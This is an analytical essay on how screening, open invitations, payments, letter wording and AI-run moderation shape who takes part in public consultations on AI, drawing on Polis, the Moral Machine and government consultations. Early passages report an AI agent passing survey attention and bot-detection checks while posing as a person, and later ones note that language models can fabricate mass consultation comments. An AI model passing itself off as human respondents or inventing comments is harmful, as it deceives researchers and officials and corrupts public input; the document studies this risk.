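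In June 2026, SpaceXAI's AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed publicly. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports an outside count for three weeks in May, which found almost the same share for eight AI accounts combined. X labels these notes as AI-written and leaves the rating to people. But the figures show that passing a test of careful work is now weak evidence that a person did the work.

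AI agents may be answering surveys without being labelled as AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that fills in questionnaires as a human would. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Attention checks can even favour such an agent over a tired person who skims the questions.

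Prolific disputes that the danger is so great. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the company. Prolific's detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, the true rate of either kind of error could still be as high as about 2.4%, and a new agent might behave differently from those five. Gordon considers the alarm about Westwood's study overblown. Critics, one of them a Prolific employee, add that it lumps together different problems, including people who use a chatbot to help them answer.

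Westwood showed that an AI agent can get through screening, but not how many do. Even a small number would be awkward in a survey about AI, because a chatbot's answers could end up in the rules for the next one. This is the strongest reason for panels to keep some threshold, but it favours checks that each respondent is a real and unique person, which an approval rate or a trick question no longer establishes.

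### Telling noise from a viewpoint

Screening can increase agreement by removing people who answer at random or by removing sincere people who disagree with the majority, though organisers sometimes take the increase as a good sign. Suppose a check removes 20 of 100 participants, and the organisers publish that 70% of the remaining 80 support a rule. If the 20 were choosing yes or no at random, support before the check was 66%, and 70% is the better estimate. If they were sincere and only 30% of them supported the rule, support before the check was 62%, and that was the better estimate.

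Asking the same question twice, the second time with the wording reversed, would separate sincere respondents from those who click at random or agree with everything. Random clickers contradict themselves about half the time, and those who agree with everything contradict themselves every time. Sincere people mostly answer consistently, whatever their view. If the people who fail a check answer consistently but hold different views from those who pass, the check is removing a viewpoint.

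Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a similar method for Community Notes. It gives contributors more weight the closer their ratings are, on average, to those the formula predicts for them. Suppose two raters each disagree with the final result 40% of the time, one on notes where her known outlook makes disagreement predictable and the other at random. The present score treats them alike, but the proposed method keeps the first rater's influence and reduces the second's. On later data, it cut the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%.

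That is decent evidence that the dissenters' ratings carried information about how contributors would rate, though not about which notes were right. The method would also miss a simple bot or someone who marks every note helpful, because both are perfectly predictable, so it would need the reversed questions as well.

A developer could test its threshold by letting in a random share of the people who fail it and asking them the same questions as everyone else. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference in support for a rule. The developer would have to pay several hundred people it would otherwise have excluded.

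## Open comment and open links: what participation records show

Anyone who hears about an open exercise can take part, without joining a panel or maintaining an approval rate. The result therefore depends mostly on where the organisers advertise and who cares enough to respond. Many organisers record little about participants, but several large exercises on AI left enough evidence to show how their participants differed from the public.

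### Recursive Public and vTaiwan

Recursive Public was one of the ten experiments that OpenAI funded in 2023. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran it with vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, describe three groups:

| Group | People | How the team reached them | Subject on Polis | Statements with at least 70% agreement |
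|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 528 | Website, social media, emails, newsletters | Priorities for AI | 307 of 389 |
| Youth | 327 | Chatham House's global youth network | Whether AI should adapt to local culture and law | 2 of 51 |
| Taiwan | 212 | vTaiwan's networks, social media, direct contact | The same | 43 of 75 |

The team had no money for recruitment and relied on people to pass on the invitation. One of the newsletters that carried it was from Effective Altruism London, part of a movement in which many people worry about the risks of advanced AI. People in the international group came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK. About 65% were men, and 52% worked in or around AI. In the Sentience Institute's national survey a year later, 19% of American adults worked with AI. The two questions were worded differently and asked in different countries, but those differences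 are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

Devine and colleagues' records show that a free invitation can bring in about a thousand interested people, although only about 700 took part in the online consultations. These records can't support their conclusion that "a significant proportion of the general public" want to take part in governing AI, because people who didn't want to take part aren't included.

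The team also concluded that people agree on broad questions about AI and divide on narrower ones. The youth group's results fit that, but the Taiwanese group discussed the same narrow subject and reached 70% agreement on more than half of its statements. The comparison is rough because each group voted on its own set of statements. But young people from many countries could easily disagree more about local culture than people who all live in Taiwan. The choice of network may therefore have affected consensus as much as the choice of question.

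vTaiwan has a defence of unrepresentative groups, which it calls "voices in the room". On this view, a consultation is legitimate if everyone with a stake in the decision has somebody there. For the conversation about Uber, that meant Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers. The approach suits a dispute with a short list of parties, provided that organisers check who came. Recursive Public's team asked only the international group about their backgrounds. In the youth group, 144 people agreed and 106 disagreed that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those traditions. A different mix of countries might have reversed that result, and nobody can tell how many of the voters lived in a very religious country.

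Records from the rest of vTaiwan's work are less detailed because Polis does not collect participants' age, sex or occupation. By 2020 vTaiwan had 200,000 people on its mailing list, according to People Powered, and the Taiwanese government supported it. It now runs without direct government support, and a typical event draws 50 people. The main evidence of who takes part is the organisers' impression that most are young and highly educated.

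A link can be open to everyone but shared where few people will see it. In 2026, 61 people at a conference in Oxford used Polis to vote on AI and community care. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports that 87% wanted AI companies to pay artists and writers for training on their work, and 64% wanted to slow AI down until people understand its effects. The most cautious of the three opinion groups had eight members. These are the views of people who chose to attend a conference about AI and society, though the word "community" in the title could lead readers to assume a broader group.

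### The same tool with a sampled group

Demos, another British think tank, has used Polis with both a recruited sample and an open link. In June 2020 it hired the survey company Dynata to recruit a group that matched the UK population on age, sex, region and social class, for a conversation about the use of personal data in political campaigns. *Polis & the Political Process* (Smith, O'Brien et al., 2020) describes this as the first use of Polis with a nationally representative sample, although only members of an online panel could take part. For another conversation, about fake news during the COVID-19 pandemic, Demos shared a link through social media and mailing lists (Social Research Association, *What is Polis?*).

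| | Sampled group | Open link |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 1,215 | 751 |
| Average votes each | 34 | 36 |
| Comments per 100 people | 54 | 38 |
| Quality of the comments | 52% unintelligible or irrelevant | "Incredibly high" |

People who came through the open link wrote much better comments than those in the sampled conversation. But some of the poor comments in the sampled conversation came from people whom an open link would probably never have attracted. The first participant in that conversation wrote "I have no strong views on this subject", and almost a third of the others agreed.

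Polis found a group of 341 people who distrusted both politicians and regulators. Half of them said they had no strong views, but 81% doubted that campaign regulators are unbiased. They were more likely than other participants to be working class and to have voted for Brexit. If an open link had missed most of them, support for regulating campaigns would have looked stronger than it was.

That remains a prediction, because the two conversations covered different subjects. A proper test would put the same statements to an open group and a sampled one at the same time. Demos used the sampled votes to estimate what the public thinks, and the open votes only to see which opinions go together.

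People recruited by sampling can also participate actively. In another Polis conversation, on AI, just over 1,000 Americans recruited by quota cast an average of 77 votes each. Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill report in *Polis 2.0* that moderators kept about 1,000 of the statements these participants wrote and removed 300.

Demos's moderators were much stricter, accepting 35 of 659 comments, and they accepted a larger share from some groups than from others. Working-class and middle-class participants wrote usable comments at similar rates (25 and 24 per 100 people), but moderators accepted about 8% of the usable comments from working-class participants and 15% of those from middle-class participants. They accepted 31% of the usable comments from people aged 25 to 34, roughly the age of both moderators. Smith and colleagues admit that prejudice could have played a part, but note that Dynata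 recruited younger people first, when fewer comments repeated an earlier point. With only 35 accepted comments, some of the class gap could be due to chance.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, the largest open exercise on machine ethics, began as a companion to a research paper. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the website on 23 June 2016 to ask visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the site crashed thirty minutes later because it had so many visitors. It eventually collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

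Each visitor to the Moral Machine website saw 13 accidents with two possible outcomes, such as killing two pedestrians or three passengers. The software varied nine factors, including the victims' ages, sex, number and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. This allowed about 26 million scenarios. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) explains that the website was open because testing nine factors on representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been close to impossible.

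The researchers measured each preference as a difference in probability. For example, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones, while visitors' preference for keeping the car on course was only 0.06.

About 493,000 visitors to the Moral Machine filled in an optional survey about themselves. Roughly 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. A majority were under 30, according to *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025).

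To see how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues sorted the American visitors into 300 categories by age, sex, income and education, then weighted each category's answers to match its share of the US population. Twenty categories had no visitors, but these made up less than 4% of the population.

Most of the results barely changed, and the five strongest preferences stayed in the same order. For example, men and women differed by at most about 0.06 on sparing female characters, on a scale from 0 to 1, so cutting the share of men from 70% to 50% would change the overall chance of sparing women by about 0.012.

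Reweighting changed the result only on whether to spare pedestrians or passengers. This is also the question where people who expect to ride in self-driving cars have the clearest reason to disagree with people who expect to encounter them on foot.

Awad and colleagues admit that reweighting relies on the strong assumption that visitors think like non-visitors in the same category. They suggest the data could instead be read as the views of technically minded people who are interested in self-driving cars and likely to buy them first. That may describe the visitors accurately, but this reading defines the target population by who took part, and it leaves out other people the cars affect, such as pedestrians who never buy one but could be hit by one.

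Nationality probably mattered more than sex or education. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in Latin America. The worldwide figure therefore depends on how many visitors came from each country. Weighting countries by population would give Indonesia and Pakistan more influence, while weighting them equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India. Awad and colleagues see arguments for and against both methods, and they did not reweight the responses by country.

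Weighting the responses cannot correct for bias introduced by how a question is framed. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies in a different format and concluded that the Moral Machine's format had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose one group or the other, so anyone who thought that a car should ignore age and status could not give that answer.

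Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the study's data as conclusive evidence of what society prefers, and hoped that governments would then hold inclusive consultations.

### Who answers government consultations

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan from universities, companies, state and tribal governments and "any other interested parties". NITRD, the federal technology programme that published the comments, lists 10,068. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that about 93% came from individuals, and that around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, with many discussing the effects on artists. Americans have many other worries about AI, so the focus on copyright looks like the work of one well-connected group with a great deal at stake.

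Two reviews of the same 10,068 comments differed on how many were worth reading. IFP, an American think tank, judged that more than 90% of the individual comments were extremely short and lacked substance, and concentrated on 721 from organisations. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, had a language model sort the comments and remove any that were unserious, off-topic or too vague. It removed 485, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", which is short but expresses a policy preference.

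Carvão and colleagues call the responses "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but the responses can't be representative if nearly all the individuals wrote about one subject. The paper counts 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from "civil society", but these totals need care because "civil society" here includes individuals, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo.

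The number of comments on a subject was a poor predictor of what went into the plan. Nearly all the individuals and many organisations raised copyright, but the plan does not mention it. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, found that the plan matched organisations' requests for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. But organisations had also often asked for a federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses, and the plan contains neither. The administration had already said it wanted American dominance in AI. Comments seem to have been most successful when they offered officials a way to do something they already wanted to do, and some of those measures would probably have been in the plan without the comments.

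Britain's consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024, had a similar imbalance. It drew more than 11,500 responses, 10,112 of them through an online form. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) reports that 88% of the online respondents wanted AI companies to obtain a licence in every case. Only 3% backed the government's preferred plan, which would have let companies train on any work unless its owner opted out. The government said the split partly reflected who had responded.

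That was a fair point, and it applies to both sides. The Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026) describes how many people in the creative industries feared competition from AI trained on their work without payment, while many AI developers wanted an exception to copyright. Britain has many more people who write, draw or play music than people who develop AI models, so a count of responses was likely to favour the first group. Complete Music Update (2025) reports that about 1,400 further responses came by email, probably including most of those from companies and trade bodies. The government said these generally expressed the same views but gave no precise figures.

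In March 2026 the government dropped its preferred plan, but it did not adopt the option that 88% had chosen either. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that the law stays essentially as it was. Large numbers of comments may be better at stopping a proposal than at getting another one adopted, although the government was also under other pressures.

Canada's consultation on its AI strategy had a different skew, toward people in technology and professional work. In October 2025, over 11,300 people gave 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). That is fewer than six answers each, so most people must have skipped most of the questions. Of those who described themselves, 35% worked in information technology or cybersecurity and another 25% in professional, scientific and technical services,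 according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). Ontario supplied 39%, close to its share of Canada's population, so checking only where people lived would have made the group seem fairly representative.

The government also invited 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports. Geist (2026) noted that it had published all of these but not the public's answers, which it had summarised with the help of several language models. The summary did not include the number of people who held each view, and BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* describes an independent attempt to count them. Anyone could check the official account of the experts' reports against the originals but could not do the same for the public's answers, which gave the experts an advantage even though the consultation was open to all.

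### Template letters, false names and machine-written text

Campaigners have long made commenting easier by writing template letters for supporters to sign. More than 3,000 responses to Britain's copyright consultation used such templates, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*. About 80 officials and analysts reviewed all the responses.

Compulsory licensing would still have had majority support without the template letters. If all 3,000 had come through the online form and supported it, removing them would lower support from 88% to 83%. People who send template letters may sincerely hold the view but lack the time to write their own, so it is unfair to treat the letters as fake. But officials can learn more from 3,000 copies about how well a campaign is organised than about how common its view is, and the copies contain only one set of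 arguments.

Fabricated comments, where the person named did not write the comment or does not exist, are a different problem. An open consultation that doesn't check identities has little protection against them. Around 40% of the individual comments on the American plan, or about 3,700, were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym. Many of the writers may have had good reasons to hide their names, such as an employer in the AI industry, but nobody can tell from the published text whether 3,700 people wrote these comments or far fewer.

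Language models make template-letter campaigns and fabricated letters easier to produce and harder to spot. Officials can recognise template letters because the wording repeats. With a language model, a campaigner could give each of 3,000 supporters a differently worded letter, or produce the 3,000 letters with no supporters at all. Fabricating letters used to require someone to write them, which now takes almost no work. The agents that pass survey checks as careful people would have even less trouble with a comment form, which usually has no checks.

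An identity check would stop much of this, but it would also exclude people who won't give their names. Officials can also remove most of the reward for cheating by listing the distinct arguments and ignoring how often each one appears, so that three thousand invented letters have no more effect than one real letter with the same argument.

Governments and volunteers increasingly use language models to make such lists, which can introduce new errors. vTaiwan tried using AI to remove offensive or emotional wording from participants' comments on a law against fraud. One comment used a Mandarin word that can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang. People Powered reports that the software replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants. Organisers can at least find such mistakes if they keep the original comments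 next to the summary.

### When an open door works

Open exercises are good at finding things the organisers didn't know to ask about. Suppose one adult in 10,000 relies on a chatbot to speak for them after a stroke, and knows of a fault that makes it dangerous. A random sample of 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including one such person. A country of 50 million adults has 5,000 of them, and if one in a hundred answers an open call, the organisers will hear from 50.

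The same arithmetic helps very small minorities, which might get no seats in a citizens' assembly and would be too small to form a group on Polis. Openness also protects people from organisers who would prefer not to hear from them. With invitations or quotas, someone has to think of a group before it can be included.

There is some evidence that open participation brings in new ideas. Demos's open conversation produced ideas about filtering content and checking facts that its researchers had not expected. mySociety (2024) records that Recursive Public's international conversation, which asked what should be "top of the agenda" for AI, drew statements about electronic waste, AI's energy use and the use of drones against poachers. Sampled groups can surprise organisers too, as the participant with no strong views did. Openness has the greatest advantage over sampling when few people have the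 relevant knowledge and they want to share it.

The defence holds when organisers are looking for facts, objections and proposals that a good decision should take into account. An objection can be sound even if only one person raises it and that person is unusual. But the defence fails when organisers report what share of people support something, because that figure depends on who stayed away. Britain's consultation was a reasonable way to learn how a copyright exception might harm an illustrator, but its responses were poor evidence of whether 88% of the British public want compulsory licences.

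Even an exercise that looks for considerations can miss people who have them. Marta, the night-shift care worker, may know exactly how a scheduling system fails her patients, but she is unlikely to read the newsletters that carried Recursive Public's invitation. If she does write in, a moderator or a language model still has to recognise her point in a short comment with spelling mistakes. Demos left such mistakes in the statements and worried that voters might judge the statements less favourably because of them.

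Organisers who want both ideas and a measure of support can collect statements through an open link, with extra effort to reach people like Marta, and then have a separate, sampled group vote on them. Polis already separates writing from voting, so this needs no new software. People who used the link could still influence the result through their choice of subjects and wording, but they could no longer raise a statement's score by turning up in large numbers.

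## Experiments on fees, payments and invitations: who accepts

The records of open exercises show who came, but only an experiment can show how the group would have changed if taking part had cost more or the invitation had been worded differently. If researchers offer $50 to one random group of people and nothing to another, the two groups are alike at the start, so any large difference in who accepts comes from the money. Some of the studies below counted the people who took part, but the German one at the end only asked people whether they would like to, which takes little effort to answer.

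### Fees and voting tokens

No well-documented exercise has charged members of the public for a say in how an AI system should behave, or made them stake money on their votes. The most likely place to find one is the cryptocurrency world. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online group whose members vote with digital tokens, which people can usually buy. Under the most common rule, someone with 1,000 tokens has ten times as many votes as someone with 100. Another rule is staking, which *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) defines as giving people voting power in proportion to the tokens or other resources they have invested or locked up.

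Some AI projects use token-weighted votes for other purposes. Bittensor, a network that trains AI across many people's computers, uses them to run its sub-networks and share out rewards. Two other projects, Modulus Labs and Giza, are exploring something similar. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) found in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that these votes cover technical settings, not the models themselves. They conclude that community governance of AI alignment has been "explored but not put into practice", partly because AI companies have little reason to give up control.

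Allen and colleagues report that wealthier members of DAOs have more power, that few members vote, and that votes are easy to buy. This fits the prediction that a fee favours people with money, but the evidence comes from groups that people often join as investors.

CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that write technical rules for the EU's AI Act, come closer to charging people to take part. Companies can follow their standards to show that they comply with the law. Experts usually join through a national standards body, and some of these charge a membership fee. Even where membership is free, somebody has to pay for the experts' time over years of meetings, which a large AI company can do far more easily than a small charity. That should skew committee membership towards industry. But companies also have more at stake in the rules, so we can't tell from membership alone how much of any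 skew is due to cost.

### What people think of unequal votes

Inclusive.AI, one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023, borrowed the voting rules of a DAO but gave the tokens away. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, describe an experiment with 177 people in two rounds. The first round had 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people living in the United States. (The paper also calls all 177 "US internet users", which doesn't fit its own account of the rounds.)

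Participants saw pictures that an image generator had made for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They discussed gender stereotypes with a chatbot and then with one another. Finally, they divided their tokens among four options for the model:

- leave it as it is
- use additional information about the user
- track and apply the user's preferences
- have users add specific tags to their requests

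The software randomly assigned each person to one of four voting systems. In two, everyone had the same number of tokens, and in the other two, a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. Half of the systems counted tokens directly. The other half used quadratic voting, in which the number of votes a person gives an option is the square root of the tokens they spend on it, so four tokens count as two votes and nine count as three.

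Quadratic voting reduces inequality but doesn't remove it. In a group of 30 with the unequal split, six people hold 80% of the tokens, and each has 16 times as many as any of the other 24. If everyone spends all their tokens on one option, each of the six has only four times as many votes as any of the others. Together they cast half of the votes instead of 80%, though they are only a fifth of the group. The method also depends on stopping people from using several accounts, because 100 tokens buy ten votes from one account but 100 votes when spread over 100 fake accounts.

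In the first round, the voting method changed how people spent their tokens. Under quadratic voting, they gave about 15% to using additional user information, compared with about 27% under the direct count. The researchers found no such effect in the second round, and the unequal split had no statistically significant effect on spending in either round.

Sharma and colleagues calculated the percentage of tokens each participant gave to each option, then averaged those percentages, so a person with many tokens counted the same as a person with few. Their analysis shows whether holding more tokens changes how people divide them, but not which option would have won if larger holdings had counted in full, so it does not establish that unequal power is harmless.

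Participants had clearer views on fairness. Those with equal tokens were almost a full point less worried, on a five-point scale, that the distribution of power could lead to unexpected outcomes. People who used quadratic voting rated the process 0.39 points fairer than those whose tokens counted directly, but slightly lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. The researchers tested many ratings, so a few of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

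Sharma and colleagues also say that quadratic voting gave marginalised people more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment can't show this, because none of the four systems was an ordinary vote with one choice each. Each round also drew on a single marginalised group, so there was no majority group that quadratic voting could have protected participants from.

*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on the same platform. The researchers asked 114 Americans how AI should interpret a video of a US presidential debate, and again varied the tokens and the voting method. Equal tokens raised participants' sense of political equality by about 0.8 points. But they were fairly satisfied with all four systems, and average satisfaction was highest, at 4.17 out of 5, in the group with unequal tokens and quadratic voting.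 The option of giving more specific facts attracted the most tokens under every system.

Neither experiment shows who would take part if votes cost money. In the 2024 study, the researchers gave participants their tokens, paid them $30 each and admitted only people who used generative AI. To test a fee, an organiser would have to quote different prices to randomly assigned groups and see who paid.

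### Paying people to answer

Researchers have studied paying people to take part much more thoroughly than charging them. They usually don't know what the people who refused would have said, but in Norway, official registers supplied part of the answer.

In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, 92% of them online, to take a survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. The agency randomly varied each online invitee's chance of winning a prepaid card worth 1,000 kroner (about $110) for completing the survey (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, *Selection in Surveys*, 2021).

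| Chance of winning the card | Average value of the offer | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 45.7% |
| 1% | $1.10 | 47.5% |
| 5% | $5.50 | 47.6% |
| 7% | $7.70 | 51.7% |
| 10% | $11 | 51.6% |

The better offers raised participation by about six percentage points, a success by the usual standard for surveys. Statistics Norway could also look up the earnings and employment of everyone it had invited, including those who never replied. Participants differed substantially from non-participants. Adjusting for many personal characteristics did little to reduce the difference, and some widely used weighting methods increased it.

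Higher pay made the sample less like the population. The people who joined only when offered more differed from non-participants even more than those who joined for less.

The payments seem to have changed the results by changing who answered rather than how they answered. When the researchers checked survey answers against the registers, 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits and 95% of answers about living with children were correct, and accuracy barely varied with the size of the offer.

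### How a higher response rate can make the error worse

Suppose 60% of the public support a rule for AI. Without payment, 46% of the people invited take part, and 65% of them support the rule, so the result is five points too high. Payment then raises participation to 52% without deterring anyone. The views of the extra 6% determine how the error changes.

| Support among the extra participants | Measured support | Error |
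|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62% | 2 points |
| 65% | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 68% | 8 points |

All three exercises would report the same response rate. An organiser who assumes that the extra people resemble those still missing is assuming that the first row applies, and in Norway that would have been wrong.

Dutz and colleagues trace the problem to people's different reasons for staying away. Some see the invitation and decide it isn't worth their time, while others never see it. Money can persuade someone who would otherwise decline, and a reminder can reach someone who missed the first message. In Norway, payments and reminders changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. In an exercise on AI, a payment might win over someone who finds the subject dull, while a second letter might reach a night-shift care worker who missed the first, and these two people could easily want different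 rules for AI.

Payment won't necessarily backfire elsewhere as it did in the Norwegian survey, which offered a small chance of a prize for filling in a form at home. The registers recorded jobs and earnings, not opinions. A citizens' assembly takes up whole weekends, so the fee may determine whether someone can afford to miss a shift. The higher pay at Sweden's climate assembly may have had this effect.

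Randomizing payment offers can also reveal bias where no register exists. Groups that receive different offers are alike at the start, so if the people who answer in each group give different answers on average, who takes part must be affecting the result, provided the money itself doesn't change what people say. Similar answers don't rule out bias, because the same people could be missing from every group.

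The test needs many respondents, though. In the worst row of the table, payment moves measured support by only about three points, and an organiser would need roughly 4,000 respondents in each group for a good chance of detecting that. Most exercises on AI have about a thousand in total. Dutz and colleagues reanalysed another experiment that had found little sign of bias, and concluded that, for all but one of the outcomes they examined, the experiment was too small to detect differences that would matter.

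A 2023 survey of AI researchers partly tested the effect of payment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the organisers offered $50, or the same amount to charity, to a random 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. To get more responses, the organisers then offered the money to everyone, which ended the comparison after a few days. They also kept the description of the survey vague in their emails, so that people with strong views on AI would not be more likely to open it. Few exercises on AI take this precaution, and it would be harder for an assembly, whose members need to know the topic before they agree to give up their weekends.

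### Three versions of a letter

Changing the wording of an invitation costs even less than changing the payment. In August 2023, Austria's statistics office invited 14,999 people to one-day citizens' assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic. In *Representative Personalities*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the letter. The standard version, "Ideas", asked for ideas and solutions. "Experience" said that people's experiences and problems mattered. "Voice" said that people see things differently, and that it was important to hear from those who had rarely been heard before.

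The researchers expected "Voice" to attract the most people because it required the least of them. In their main analysis, about 17% more people accepted after receiving "Voice" than after receiving "Ideas", while "Experience" made almost no difference compared with "Ideas". The size of the "Voice" effect is very uncertain, as the standard error is compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 1% to about 40%. The main analysis gives more weight to people in the larger Austrian states. In an appendix table that seems to leave out these weights, the effect is only about 7%, which could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect was largest in Vienna.

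Education mattered far more than wording. People who had passed the Matura, the school-leaving exam that qualifies Austrians for university, had about 2.4 times the odds of accepting. They made up 21% of those invited. If a small share of invitees accepted, as is usual for assemblies, Matura holders would have made up about 40% of those who did.

Bechtold and colleagues also report that the "Voice" letter made people with the Matura more likely to accept and, contrary to the researchers' hopes, made people without the Matura slightly less likely to accept. This finding looks unreliable because the statistical model has no separate term for education. Its estimate for people with the Matura therefore combines the effect of the letter with their greater willingness to accept any invitation. That estimate is 0.85, almost the same as the education gap in the main analysis (0.87).

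Accepting meant only ticking a box on a reply card. To learn about the people who came, the researchers gave 316 of them a questionnaire at the start of the day. It measured "locus of control", or how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Participants averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.50 in a separate survey of Austrians. Age could explain part of the gap, because the survey was aimed at people aged 18 to 59, while the assemblies also included older people, who tended to score higher.

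Participants who received "Voice" scored between 0.13 and 0.18 points lower than those who received "Ideas". A difference of that size, produced by a few sentences, would close roughly a third of the gap. An assembly on AI could have the same imbalance. People who feel in charge of their lives may see a chatbot as a tool they can use or ignore, while someone whose employer schedules their shifts by algorithm may see it differently.

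The "Experience" letter also drew attendees who reported more harm from the pandemic to their physical health, mental health and careers, though not to their finances, hobbies, social lives or freedom. A letter asking for people's experiences of AI might similarly attract people whom AI has helped or harmed, and few who have hardly noticed it. Such a group would suit an exercise looking for problems, but not one measuring how common they are.

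### Telephone and web recruitment

Random sampling should invite a more representative group than a web link does, but that advantage may not last until the event. *Understanding Participant Representativeness in Deliberative Events* compares a Deliberative Poll that recruited by dialling random telephone numbers with a deliberative event that recruited through a web survey of whoever was easy to reach. At both events, attendees were older and better educated than the population.

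The organisers didn't assign people to telephone or web recruitment at random, and the two events differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Norwegian or Austrian experiments. But it includes data on who attended, and it covers two stages of recruitment separately. That matters because someone can answer a few questions on the phone and still decide against spending a day in a meeting. If education strongly affects that decision, even a representative telephone sample can lead to a meeting attended mostly by graduates.

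A random sample still has an advantage over an open web survey, because organisers can measure how many of the people they invited didn't take part. If they ask a few questions on the first call, they can also measure how those people differed from the ones who came. With an open web survey, they can't know how many people saw the link and ignored it.

### Telling people that AI will help run the discussion

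Many organisers now use AI to run their exercises. OpenAI noted that nearly all of its ten grant projects used it, for example as a chatbot or to transcribe speech. In Inclusive.AI, each participant first talked with a chatbot. Anyone who objected to that would have had a reason to leave before the voting started.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested how people react to such plans. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or keeping participation balanced. The researchers described three tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by people. After each description, they asked how interested the person would be in taking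 part.

Interest averaged 3.95 overall and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task. This effect was small, about 15% of a standard deviation, but very clear. People also expected a lower-quality discussion. They were especially reluctant to have AI summarise, organise or combine what participants had said, the jobs many experts think it does best. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

People varied widely around this average. The model predicts a drop of 0.56 points for someone who rated the risks of AI two points above average and was typical in other respects, but only 0.04 for a similar person who rated them two points below average. People who saw more benefits in AI, used it more, or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour also minded less. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

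Losing people who are wary of AI can change the result of a discussion about how AI should behave, because they are the people most likely to want stricter rules. It might matter little in a discussion about bus routes. Suppose half the public are wary of AI, and 70% of them want a certain limit on chatbots, compared with 30% of everyone else. True support is then 50%. If using AI to run the discussion drives away a fifth of the wary people, measured support falls to 48%. If it drives away half of them, it falls to 43%. An education quota wouldn't correct for this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that this divide doesn't follow the familiar divides of education and social class.

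Nobody knows which of those figures is closer to the truth, because the German experiment measured stated interest, not attendance. Income, education and having young children had no clear effect on people's answers, and people in full-time work were slightly more interested than others. The researchers suspect that being short of money or time matters more when people actually have to give it up. A dislike of AI might then matter less than the date of the meeting, or it might be the final reason to stay at home. The design could also have exaggerated the effect, since everyone read about both AI and human organisers and could compare them. But an online panel probably includes few people who avoid technology, which would make the effect look too small.

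Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention earlier research in which people who had experienced AI mediation were more satisfied with it than with human mediation. Experience may well change people's minds, but only after they have agreed to take part. OpenAI's grant teams heard similar unease from a few participants, who were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy and wanted to know when and how organisers were using it. An organiser who explains this in the invitation may lose some wary people, but waiting until participants arrive gives them a good reason to distrust the result.

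## Experiments that change whose feedback a model learns from

A gate can shift the opinions an exercise collects without changing the model. In the earlier example, 65% of participants backed a rule that 52% of the public supported. If those percentages had been support for one of two chatbot answers, a developer who always used the more popular answer would have picked the same one either way. The error would change that developer's choice only if it moved support for an answer from one side of 50% to the other. To learn how often that happens, researchers have to collect feedback from different groups of people and compare the resulting models.

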